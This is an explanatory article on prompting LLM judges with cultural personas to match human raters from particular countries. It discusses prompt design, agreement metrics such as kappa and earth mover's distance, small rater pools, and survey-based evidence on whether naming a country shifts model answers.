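# Giving LLM judges cultural personas to reproduce human raters

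## What a judge with a cultural persona is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts, images or behaviour in place of a human rater. Researchers use LLM judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and because much of what they want to measure, such as whether an answer is helpful or an outfit suits a wedding, has no answer key. Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as someone from a named country or culture. A judge with a cultural persona combines the two. The researcher begins the prompt with a description of a person, such as a young woman from mainland China, and asks the model to score as she would. Researchers hope to get scores close to those of real raters from that culture without having to recruit and pay them.

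### How a judge returns a score, and where the score goes

The input to a judge is ordinary text, sometimes with an image attached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the model gives one item a number; in pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two; in reference-guided scoring, it rates an answer against one known to be good. The prompts are often short. A pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) casts the model as an expert evaluator, lists four qualities to consider (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and ends with a request for a single integer from 0 to 100, without explanation. A program then reads the score from the reply.

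A model that follows such a prompt has normally gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into one that follows requests. A base model only continues text, so it might well respond to the same prompt by writing a fifth quality.

Leaderboards rank AI systems by judges' scores, and developers train models on them. Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preference data, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes, while pointwise scores are used in reward modelling, which means building the automatic scorer that steers a model's training. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a judge favours one culture's taste, the leaderboard will too, and so will the next model trained on the judge's scores.

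Judges also score behaviour. In *PersonaArena* (2026), three judge models rate how well a language model plays a character in a social scene, and a fourth resolves the disagreement if their scores differ too much. SOTOPIA, which also simulates social encounters, uses a model as judge too. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) uses a judge to score transcripts of conversations with AI systems from 1 to 10 for the presence of behaviours such as political bias or encouraging a user's delusions.

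Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists standard measures that include the rate of agreement, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) and Spearman's correlation (whether two sets of scores put the items in the same order). On matters of taste, however, the result depends on which people the judge is compared with.

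Lee and colleagues use a picture of a ready meal from a convenience store as an illustration when introducing a study in which American and Chinese raters scored the same images. They write that many Americans associate such food with low quality, whereas convenience stores in mainland China are known for fresh, reliable prepared meals. If, to use invented numbers, the Americans gave the meal an average of 2 out of 5 and the Chinese gave it 4, a judge that returned 4 would match the Chinese average but be two points too high for the Americans. Averaging the two groups together would give a human score of 3, so a judge that returned 3 would look perfect while matching neither group. Neither group is mistaken about the food, since both know what it is and where it came from.

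A judge's reference pool is the group of raters from one culture with whom researchers compare it. Lee and colleagues recruited five American and five mainland Chinese raters through university-affiliated social media groups. All ten identified with the relevant culture, spoke its language fluently, spent at least ten hours a week on its social media and were between 24 and 30 years old. They also had to be comfortable in both cultures. The study uses "American" and "mainland Chinese" as labels for these pools, not as claims about whole nations. It is sensible to read such labels the same way in other studies, taking "matches Chinese raters" to mean that a judge matches the particular people the researchers recruited.

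### What goes into the prompt

The prompts in *Jury Duty* start with the persona, followed by the item, which is an image with a question about it, such as how good a meal looks. They end with the rating instruction: "Respond with ONLY a single integer from 1 to 5." If the model replied with anything else, the researchers repeated the request up to five times in stricter words.

An unconditioned judge gets the same prompt without the persona and serves as the baseline that shows what the persona changed. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026), which studies image prompts that look innocent except to people from one region, uses this design. Its "culture-blind" judge uses the same model, rubric and prompt as the six regional persona judges, minus the persona.

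Personas range from a few words to something like a biography. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) proposed "cultural prompting" in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told the model that it was "an average human being" born in and living in a given country. The basic persona of Lee and colleagues is hardly more detailed. It begins "You are a Chinese person" and instructs the model to respond as a typical Chinese person would, drawing on Chinese values, norms and intuitions. Their advanced persona drops the word "typical" and describes someone who self-identifies as part of Chinese culture, is between 24 and 30, regularly uses WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and is fluent in simplified Chinese. These are, nearly word for word, the criteria they used to recruit the Chinese pool. The basic persona describes a different target, a typical Chinese person, which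 a bicultural 26-year-old may well not be.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds each persona from one real survey participant's attributes, such as age, religion, education and household income. The prompt can also include that participant's earlier answers, and it tells the model not to "speak in generalities".

A persona need not be an ordinary member of the culture. The six personas of Jang and colleagues are all cultural anthropologists, such as Dr. Lin Weizhen for East Asia, and each has a fixed description of its region's history and social norms. An anthropologist would know why a certain gesture insults people in the region, which helps in catching hidden insults. But an expert can know why others take offence without being offended herself, so her scores may differ from those of the people she studies.

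The wording also varies. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found three common ways of assigning the role in prompts from 47 earlier papers: direct address ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and a mock interview in which the persona has already stated her gender or ethnicity. The interview form also suits a base model, which only has to continue the transcript. Researchers signal the group with either an explicit label or a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez". All these prompts describe the speaker. A prompt can instead describe the audience, as *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) does with "You are talking to a fireman", but that doesn't tell a judge whose standards to use.

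An instruction-tuned model already has a character, that of a helpful AI assistant, and the persona may only partly displace it. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), often takes on a human persona as soon as a prompt assigns one, but its replies tend to acknowledge the role-play when a user asks directly. Lutz and colleagues had models write self-descriptions and discarded those in which the model had dropped the persona and answered as an AI assistant. They could spot these lapses by reading the text, but when a judge replies only "4", a reader can't tell whether it has dropped the persona.

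### Four instructions that look alike

Researchers give LLM judges four different instructions, and often describe all of them as taking a cultural perspective. They correspond to four ways of questioning a person, such as a man in Chengdu who is tired of convenience-store dinners. He gives a ready meal a 2, but says most people he knows would give it a 4. He also says it would certainly not be acceptable to serve it to his future in-laws. He might answer any of these questions a little differently if asked in English instead of Mandarin.

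Scoring as a member of the culture means giving the rating that such a person would personally give. Members differ, so more than one score can be right. Predicting what a member would say is a question about the group, and a survey could in principle supply the correct answer. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) words its question as a prediction: "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" Lutz and colleagues describe the same contrast as responding *as* a persona and responding *about* one.

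In practice, role-play and forecasting are hard to separate. Asking for a "typical" Chinese person or an "average" human being turns role-play into something close to a forecast of the middle of the group, which leaves out individuals like the man from Chengdu with his 2. Telling the judge to respond as one specific person, with no generalities, pushes it toward individual opinion. A judge's designer should decide which of the two they want, because the answers should agree with one another only if they are forecasts.

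Applying a culture's norms as rules is a different task again, in which each question has an answer key. *NormAd* (2024) states norms as rules of thumb, with openings such as "One must...", and turns them into short stories, each with the question of whether the character's action was socially acceptable. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reuses this material in its hardest form, where the only cultural information the model receives is the name of the country. In one story, Sarah wears a formal dress to a casual meeting at a friend's house in Australia, and the model has to say whether that is acceptable there.

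*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) draws a similar distinction for human annotation. It calls a task prescriptive if raters apply one belief set by the guidelines, and descriptive if they report their own beliefs. Norm questions are near the prescriptive end, while rating how appetising the convenience-store meal looks is descriptive, because no rule determines the answer. A judge could therefore know every rule of Chinese etiquette and still misjudge what Chinese raters like, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

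Some researchers name no culture and let the prompt's language stand for it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, treats a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) argues that texts in a culture's dominant language probably contain knowledge of that culture that is scarcer elsewhere. A prompt in that language may therefore draw out that knowledge. Tao and colleagues object that Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish are each spoken in many countries with different values. Also, many people who write in English for work would rather convey their own values than American ones.

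Having a model answer in a culture's language also has a different effect from giving it a persona from that culture. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 requests for advice on personal and workplace relations in two ways. In one, the model was asked and answered in, for example, Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, it was asked in English and answered in English as a native Korean speaker. Across twelve languages, the persona answers contained more words of warmth and affiliation but were less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding a less direct route, they chose confrontation more often with the persona. For example, when asked about a boyfriend who meets all criticism with "I didn't mean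 to", GPT-5.5 chose the less direct route in Korean but confrontation when it played a Korean in English.

Won and Hu did not ask any Korean speakers for their advice, so the experiment cannot show which method comes closer to the advice they would give. It does show that the two methods are not interchangeable. To separate the two effects, researchers combine each persona with each prompt language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combines American and Chinese personas with prompts in English and simplified Chinese, and Lee and colleagues do the same.

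### Situated raters and the labels for them

Giving an LLM judge a cultural persona rests on the idea that human judgment is situated, meaning that how people rate something depends on their culture and circumstances. Ayad and colleagues take the term "situated" from Lucy Suchman's work on situated action and stress that people learn how to perceive behaviour, and learn it differently in different places. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual way of collecting ratings for treating raters as interchangeable. They add that the parts of a person's background that matter vary from one question to the next. For example, growing up in Sichuan may affect how someone rates a noodle dish but not how she rates a doorway.

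A situated rater therefore has relevant experience as well as the right demographic attributes. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a study of tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Residents with ties to the community labeled the tweets markedly differently from social-work students who had trained for the task but lacked that experience.

Belonging to the right group may not be enough either. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender on a five-point scale. Those recruited for relevant personal experience felt more closely connected to the posts (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from other raters'. Harm ratings were higher after a short conversation about the rater's own life, averaging 3.12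 against 2.78 without it. The posts were deliberately hard cases, and some raters may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Still, if people can belong to a group without it affecting their ratings, there is some reason to doubt that merely naming the group in a prompt will change a model's ratings much.

A person's culture, country and ethnicity often don't match. Tao and colleagues define culture as a way of life that members of a society learn and pass on. A country is a state with borders, and ethnicity is shared descent. A Malaysian accountant of Chinese descent, a Mongol herder with a Chinese passport and a Shanghai-born engineer who has settled in Seattle are each Chinese in one sense but not in another. The phrase "born in and living in China" covers only the herder. "You are a Chinese person" might cover all three, and "you self-identify as part of Chinese culture" could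 well include the accountant and exclude the herder.

Most studies settle for country as the cultural label because population data are organized by country. Ayad and colleagues do this but acknowledge that class, gender, religion and ethnicity cut across country. Jang and colleagues use whole regions but record the specific place each item belongs to. The choice is defensible as long as the persona and the reference pool use the label in the same sense. Otherwise, a poor match may come from the label rather than the model.

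If the persona corresponds to the pool of human raters, we can test whether the model's scores for the ready meal match those of the people it is supposed to imitate.

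## What it means to reproduce a culture's ratings

Suppose five mainland Chinese raters give the ready meal 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 out of 5, an average of 4, and five Americans give it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, an average of 2. A judge could reproduce these ratings in four senses, and it can succeed in one while failing in the rest.

### Four targets

The hardest target is each rater's own score. The judge gets a separate persona for each of the five Chinese raters and has to return 2 for the man who is tired of convenience-store dinners and 5 for the two people who love them. The group's mean or majority score is much easier, since the judge only has to return a single 4 here. The mean and majority can differ. If three raters gave 5 and two gave 1, the majority score would be 5 and the mean 3.4. The group's full distribution, meaning the share of raters who chose each point on the scale, falls between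 these two targets in difficulty. A judge can also try to reproduce the differences between groups, such as the two points by which the Chinese average exceeds the American one.

A judge that returned 4 for all five Chinese personas would match the mean exactly, but nobody in its simulated group would dislike the meal. If it returned the right five scores but gave the 2 to the wrong person, it would match both the mean and the distribution while misjudging at least two people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) make the same point in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by imagining a model's predictions shuffled among the participants. The average and the spread stay the same, but each prediction may now belong to a different person. Conversely, a judge that averaged 5 for its Chinese personas and 3 for its American ones would be a point too high for both groups but still get the gap between them right.

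A judge that got every individual right would also hit the other three targets, but one that is only partly right about individuals may miss them. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models of a population made up of three groups. Each model reproduces the overall distribution perfectly, and all three come about equally close to the separate groups. But one gives every group the same distribution, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third gets the amount of difference right but assigns it to the wrong groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) similarly distinguishes between individual answers, overall distributions, and the relations between people's attributes and their answers.

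Which target matters depends on what the ratings are for. A company choosing which of ten ready meals to sell in Chengdu needs only the average scores, or even just their order. To learn whether one customer in ten would find an advertisement insulting, it needs the distribution, because the average could be favorable either way. Most published tests check only averages. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used LLM predictions in place of human answers, of which 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared the predictions with individual participants' answers.

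### Measures for single scores

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so adding a constant to every score or stretching the scale doesn't change it.

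Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered scales. With the usual quadratic weights, it is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between judge and human scores to the average squared gap expected if those scores were paired at random. A two-point miss therefore counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

To see how the measures differ, take four meals that a pool scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three invented judges:

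| Judge | Scores | MAE | Pearson's r | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Muddled | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All three judges have the same MAE, although the constant judge can't tell a good meal from a bad one. The generous judge has a perfect correlation despite overrating every meal, so Pearson's r would not reveal this kind of calibration failure. Kappa differs across the three, but a single kappa of 0.6 or 0.7 doesn't show whether a judge is generous or muddled. The difference matters because generosity is easier to correct. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that systematically biased predictions can still rank people correctly, and a set of human labels can then correct the shift.

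Correlation is also uninformative when nearly everything gets the same score. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge and the human experts both gave some near-ceiling scores, which left little variation to correlate. A low r in such a case need not mean that the raters disagreed much.

The comparison also depends on what researchers average first. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's answers to 100 dilemmas on each of nine cultural dimensions, from 1 to 7. It averages the 100 scores, takes the distance from the country's published score, and then averages these distances over the nine dimensions. The result is an MAE between means. A model that scored 2 on half the dilemmas and 6 on the other half would perfectly match a country whose score is 4. That may be acceptable for comparing national profiles,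 which is the paper's purpose, but the MAE contains no information about individual people or how they differ.

The opposite problem arises when a study claims to predict individuals. A surrogate that ignores the persona and gives each question the average human answer will have a small MAE wherever people mostly agree. Its answers will also correlate well with each person's across questions, because some questions get higher answers than others. Ahn and colleagues tried such a baseline on four datasets, and it beat the LLM's persona-based predictions on all of them, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point accuracy scales. They therefore subtract the average answer to each question and test whether the model predicts each person's deviation from it. The squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was only 1.8% to 10.8%. For a judge with a cultural persona, the equivalent check is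 whether it beats a judge that gives every member of the pool the pool's average.

### Comparing whole distributions

MAE, correlation and kappa all require a single human score to compare with each of the judge's scores. When an item has several human ratings, researchers must therefore compare the judge with one rater at a time or combine the ratings into a mean or majority. Combining them makes sense if the differences between raters are errors in measuring one true value. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) instead treats the observed distribution of human labels as the target, because variation among people isn't necessarily noise.

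A judge has to produce a distribution before it can be compared with the distribution of human ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ask a model to choose among five options marked A to E, record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next word of its reply, and rescale these five probabilities to sum to 1. If the model gives option C a probability of 0.3, they treat this as a prediction that 30% of the group would choose C. This is a substantial assumption, because the 0.3 might equally be the model's confidence that everyone in the group would choose C. They also acknowledge that the first-letter probabilities can differ from the answer the model would give if it wrote at length.

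They compare the two distributions using earth mover's distance (EMD). If one pictures each distribution as heaps of earth along the rating scale, EMD is the smallest amount of work that turns one set of heaps into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. On a scale with K points it has a simple formula:

EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|, with k = K

Here P₁ is the share of the judge's distribution p at the lowest point, P₂ the share at the lowest two points, and so on; the Qs are the same running totals for the human distribution q. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when one distribution sits entirely at the bottom of the scale and the other entirely at the top. Occhipinti and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity score:

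s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

This measure runs from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match. Other measures of divergence, such as Kullback–Leibler, treat the five points as unordered categories, so mistaking "not offensive at all" for "very offensive" counts as no worse an error than mistaking it for the next point up.

The conditioning gain, Δs, is the judge's s with the persona minus its s without it, both measured against the same group's ratings. It is positive when the persona moves the judge's ratings closer to the group's and negative when it moves them further away.

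### A worked example

Occhipinti and colleagues study personas based on gender, age, race and education, but the same arithmetic applies to culture. In one of their items, a Reddit comment attacks, with some swearing, "old pseudo-religious" men who make laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. With the five points spaced evenly from 0 to 1, both groups have a mean of 0.375. A judge designed to match only the mean would therefore have the same target for both groups, although the men's ratings clustered just below the middle and the women's ranged from one end of the scale to the other.

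The table shows these ratings beside the probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. Occhipinti and colleagues report an s of 0.91 and 0.67 for the two personas, each against its own group. The means and the other scores are calculated from their probabilities.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | s with men | s with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | | |
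| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | | |
| No persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Man persona | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Woman persona | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The unconditioned judge's running totals over the first four points are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and the women's are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24, which add up to an EMD of 1.45. Dividing by 4 and subtracting from 1 gives an s of about 0.64. The same steps give 0.76 for the men.

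With the woman persona, s rises to 0.67, so Δs is positive but small (a little under 0.04 before rounding), which suggests that the judge moved slightly closer to the women. The persona made the match between their mean ratings worse, however. The judge's mean fell from 0.62 to 0.05, while the women's was 0.375, so the judge went from 0.24 too high to about 0.33 too low. Δs is positive because half the women chose A, to which the judge gave no weight without the persona. With the persona, the judge gave almost no weight to C or E, though one woman chose each.

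The man persona raised the judge's similarity to the men, s, from 0.76 to 0.91, but it raised the similarity to the women just as much, from 0.64 to 0.80. The unconditioned judge had rated the comment as more offensive than either group did, and the man persona happened to correct that. It matched the women better than the woman persona did. The judge also got the difference between the groups wrong, since its two personas' mean ratings are 0.31 apart, while the real men and women have the same mean.

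Occhipinti and colleagues check for this by comparing how far a persona moves the judge's mean with how far the group's own mean lies from that of all raters. The two should be about equal. On this comment both groups' means equal the overall mean, so a faithful persona would have changed the shape of the judge's distribution but not its mean. The judge's general overestimate would remain and would have to be corrected separately. A single comment with eight raters is weak evidence about the model, but Occhipinti and colleagues also find across their full data that personas often shift ratings in a direction unrelated to the group.

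Another weakness of the score s is that an uninformed guess can score high when the human ratings are spread out. In the same example, a judge that gave each of the five options a probability of 0.2 would score 0.85 against the women's widely spread ratings, higher than Llama scored with any prompt. The same guess would score only 0.78 against the men, who agreed more.

This matters when researchers compare different kinds of models. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, while instruction-tuned models average 0.27. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also calculate mode accuracy, which credits the judge only if its most probable option is also the group's most common answer. Here the woman persona changes the judge's most probable option from D to A, the group's most common answer. So for this one persona and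 comment, mode accuracy improves, s improves slightly, and the error in the mean gets worse. A study that reports only one of these measures can make the persona look better or worse than it is.

### How far the raters agree with one another

If members of a pool disagree about a meal, no single score can match all of them. Researchers therefore measure agreement within the pool before comparing the pool with a judge. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement for any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In Lee and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.86 among the five Americans and 0.74 among the five mainland Chinese, while the correlation between the two pools' average scores was −0.12. The raters within each pool shared a fairly consistent standard, but the standard differed between the pools.

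Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should report a judge's agreement with each pool of raters separately. In their example, a judge that correlates at 0.50 with American raters and 0.10 with Chinese raters is skewed toward American preferences rather than good at judging human preference in general. The highest weighted kappa between any of their six models and either pool was 0.27, which is low, but the kappa between the two human pools was below zero. A judge can therefore agree with human raters more than the two pools agree with each other, simply because its ratings are close to one pool's.

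When raters from the same pool hardly agree, a judge has little to match. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between human readers and argues that this "caps everything", because no judge can be validated against a reference that doesn't exist. This is right about validation, but a judge may still agree with people more than they agree with one another. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models scored 67% and humans 57% on F1, a common measure of label accuracy.

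One reason is that an average of several raters is easier to match than a single rater. Each rater has quirks that partly cancel out when researchers combine the ratings. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing three individual coders with their majority vote raised the models' agreement with humans by an average of 0.08 on alpha, although the models' answers stayed the same. In the managerial study, the judge likewise tracked the average of 16 experts more closely than the experts tracked one another. This doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, since the experts had the harder target. A fairer test would leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the remaining 15.

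Disagreement among human raters can also make a poor judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that if two people give an item different labels, a third label picked at random will match one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. The paper groups items by how much people agreed. On items with nearly perfect human agreement, humans correlated with each other much more than with machines, a gap that the items with more disagreement had obscured.

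How well a judge can predict an individual rater's scores is limited by how consistent that rater is. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, about 2,000 people answered the same survey questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people deviated from the average answer persisted from one occasion to the next. The remaining 39% was noise that no judge could predict. The LLM's predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation, so most of what it missed was stable differences between people. The stable share could well differ for ratings of images or behaviour. Researchers need a repeat session like this to tell whether a judge missed a rater's lasting preferences or only their mood that day.

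### Small pools

A pool of four or five people only roughly represents the group it came from. None of the four men found the Reddit comment entirely inoffensive, but even if half of all men did, one in sixteen random samples of four would include none of them. If men in general were split evenly between B and C, a judge that predicted this perfectly would still get an s below 1 on most samples of four, because only three in eight such samples split two–two.

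Averaging over many items reduces this noise in the overall score, so Lee and colleagues can learn something from ten raters and 626 images. Averaging does not help if the five raters from a culture are unusual members of it, because their peculiarities recur on every image.

Rater pools of different sizes cause a subtler problem. A judge can overlap more easily with a reference built from several raters than with a single rating, because several raters usually cover more points on the scale. In the data of Occhipinti and colleagues, each text has about six ratings in total, and many texts have only one rating by a Black or an Asian rater. To check whether this explained the judges' closer match with White raters, they kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. Most of the gap disappeared for base models. For instruction-tuned models it shrank,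 but every model still matched White raters best. The size of such gaps therefore depends partly on how many people from each group rated each text, even where the order of the groups does not.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimates how much of the disagreement over an item comes from differences between groups of raters. It finds that about 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate and that more add little. Few studies can get that many raters for every culture. More detailed personas make the shortage worse, because fewer real people fit each description. A judge can play a 26-year-old Sichuanese engineer with two children as easily as "a Chinese person", but finding 20 such engineers to rate the ready meal is much harder. Occhipinti and colleagues use only two attributes per persona for this reason.

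### Typical of the country, or one's own view

What the ratings represent also depends on the question the raters answered. Agarwal and colleagues showed 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to compete with coworkers for a promotion. One answer in each pair came from a model they had trained on survey data from the rater's country, and the other came from a comparison model. They asked raters: "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" They also asked which response better matched the rater's own values, partly to help raters distinguish the two. They analysed only the answers about the country.

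Agarwal and colleagues chose this question because a small pool of evaluators can't represent a nation. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, for example, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Their own values would mainly be those of young men on a crowdsourcing site, but young men may still know what older women in their country tend to think. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the question only reduces the sampling problem.

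The drawback is that the ratings now measure what raters think is typical of their country rather than their own views. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony and unity, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. If all five Chinese raters were like the man in Chengdu, who gave a 2 himself but guessed that everyone else would give a 4, the typicality question would produce a unanimous 4 and the personal question a unanimous 2. Typicality ratings also can't serve as the target for a distribution of opinion, because their spread reflects differing guesses about the country rather than differing tastes.

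Typicality ratings are a sensible reference for a judge told to respond as a typical Chinese person, but a poor one for a judge told to play a particular individual. People's ideas of what is typical of their country may also include the same stereotypes that a model has picked up from its training text. A judge that had learned only those stereotypes could match people's typicality ratings closely but be bad at predicting what those people like.

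## Why naming a country might work, and the survey evidence

"You are a Chinese person" adds five words to a prompt and no facts about China. If those words move a judge's scores toward those of Chinese raters, the relevant knowledge must already be in the model. The case for cultural prompting rests on four premises:

1. A model's training text links cultures to judgments.
2. A persona that names a culture calls up those links.
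3. What it calls up fits real members of the culture.
4. What holds for survey answers also holds for scoring other people's texts and acts.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe the assumption behind country prompts: models learned in training which values go with which groups, and a prompt can draw out that knowledge.

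A judge works only if all four premises hold. A model may have been trained on thousands of Chinese reviews of convenience-store meals and still not use them when told to be Chinese. It may draw on American travel blogs instead, and so give a visitor's idea of Chinese taste. Or it may answer survey questions about food much as Chinese people do and still misjudge which photographs of ready meals they find appetising. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, because they already hold answers from large samples in many countries.

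### From American polls to 107 countries

Cultural prompting grew out of research into whose opinions a model gives when nobody tells it whom to represent. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,489 questions from Pew opinion polls to nine models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) summarises the results. No model fully matched the American public, and text-davinci-003, then a recent OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, matched it worst. The models were worst at representing people over 65, widowed people and people who often attended religious services. Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward particular groups, for example by telling them to pretend to be a member. This usually helped only a little, and the gaps between groups remained.

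In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of people in different countries, rather than those of American groups. Without a persona, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Naming a country could bring the answers closer to those of its people, though the researchers warned that it could also produce stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Turkish or Chinese did not consistently improve the match.

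Tao and colleagues, who named the method, tested it on 107 countries and territories. They used ten survey questions that place each country on a map with two axes, survival versus self-expression values and traditional versus secular values. One question asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. Five OpenAI models answered first as "an average human being" and then as an average human being from each country, in up to ten wordings. (*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) repeats the prompt almost word for word.) Tao and colleagues then measured the distance on the map between each model's position and the real country's.

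| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Share of countries brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country helped for a similar share of countries in older and newer models, but the benefit was larger in the newer ones. It cut the mean distance by 12% for GPT-3 and by 35% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining mean distance of 1.57 is still about as large as the gap between its default position and Uruguay's.

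Results also varied widely around the average. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Some loss is expected where the default answers already fit, since almost any change makes them worse, but the Finnish persona ended up further from Finland than the average persona was from its own country. A good starting point also can't explain the result for Taiwan, where the distance started at 2.40 and grew to 3.94. Anyone who wants a judge to stand in for Finnish raters should therefore check whether it does better without a persona.

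### Ten models and eleven languages

Tao and colleagues tested only one company's models, and only in English. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave ten models from American, European and Chinese developers 63 items from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's Values Survey Module. They prompted the models in eleven languages, one for each of eleven countries. Some prompts asked the model to reply from the perspective of "a human", and others from the perspective of a person of a specific nationality, such as a Turkish person. The experiment produced 332,640 replies.

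One of the two kinds of correlation that *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports takes a single question and measures whether personas differ between countries in the same way people do. For example, if Egyptians rate religion as more important than the Dutch do, the Arab persona should rate it higher than the Dutch persona. On the 23 World Values Survey questions with enough variation to analyse, the average correlation was 0.44 for personas in English, 0.38 for personas in the country's own language, and 0.23 when the language was the only cue to the country. The gaps were wider on Hofstede's six dimensions, where the correlations were 0.53, 0.28 and 0.10 respectively. Naming the country therefore produced higher correlations than only using its language, and on this measure doing both was worse than using an English persona.

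The personas did best on questions about the importance of religion and whether casual sex and sex before marriage are justifiable. They did worst on questions such as how important politics is, or how important it is to know about science in daily life, where the correlations were negative. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that large differences between countries are easier to reproduce than small ones. Perhaps people also write more about how religious a country is than about how much its citizens care about science.

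The other correlation compares the pattern of answers across all 23 questions, one country at a time. The table shows the results for English prompts, averaged over the ten models. The last column compares each persona's answers with those of real Americans.

| Country | "A human", compared with the country's people | Country persona, compared with the country's people | Country persona, compared with Americans |
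|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Egypt (Arab persona) | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
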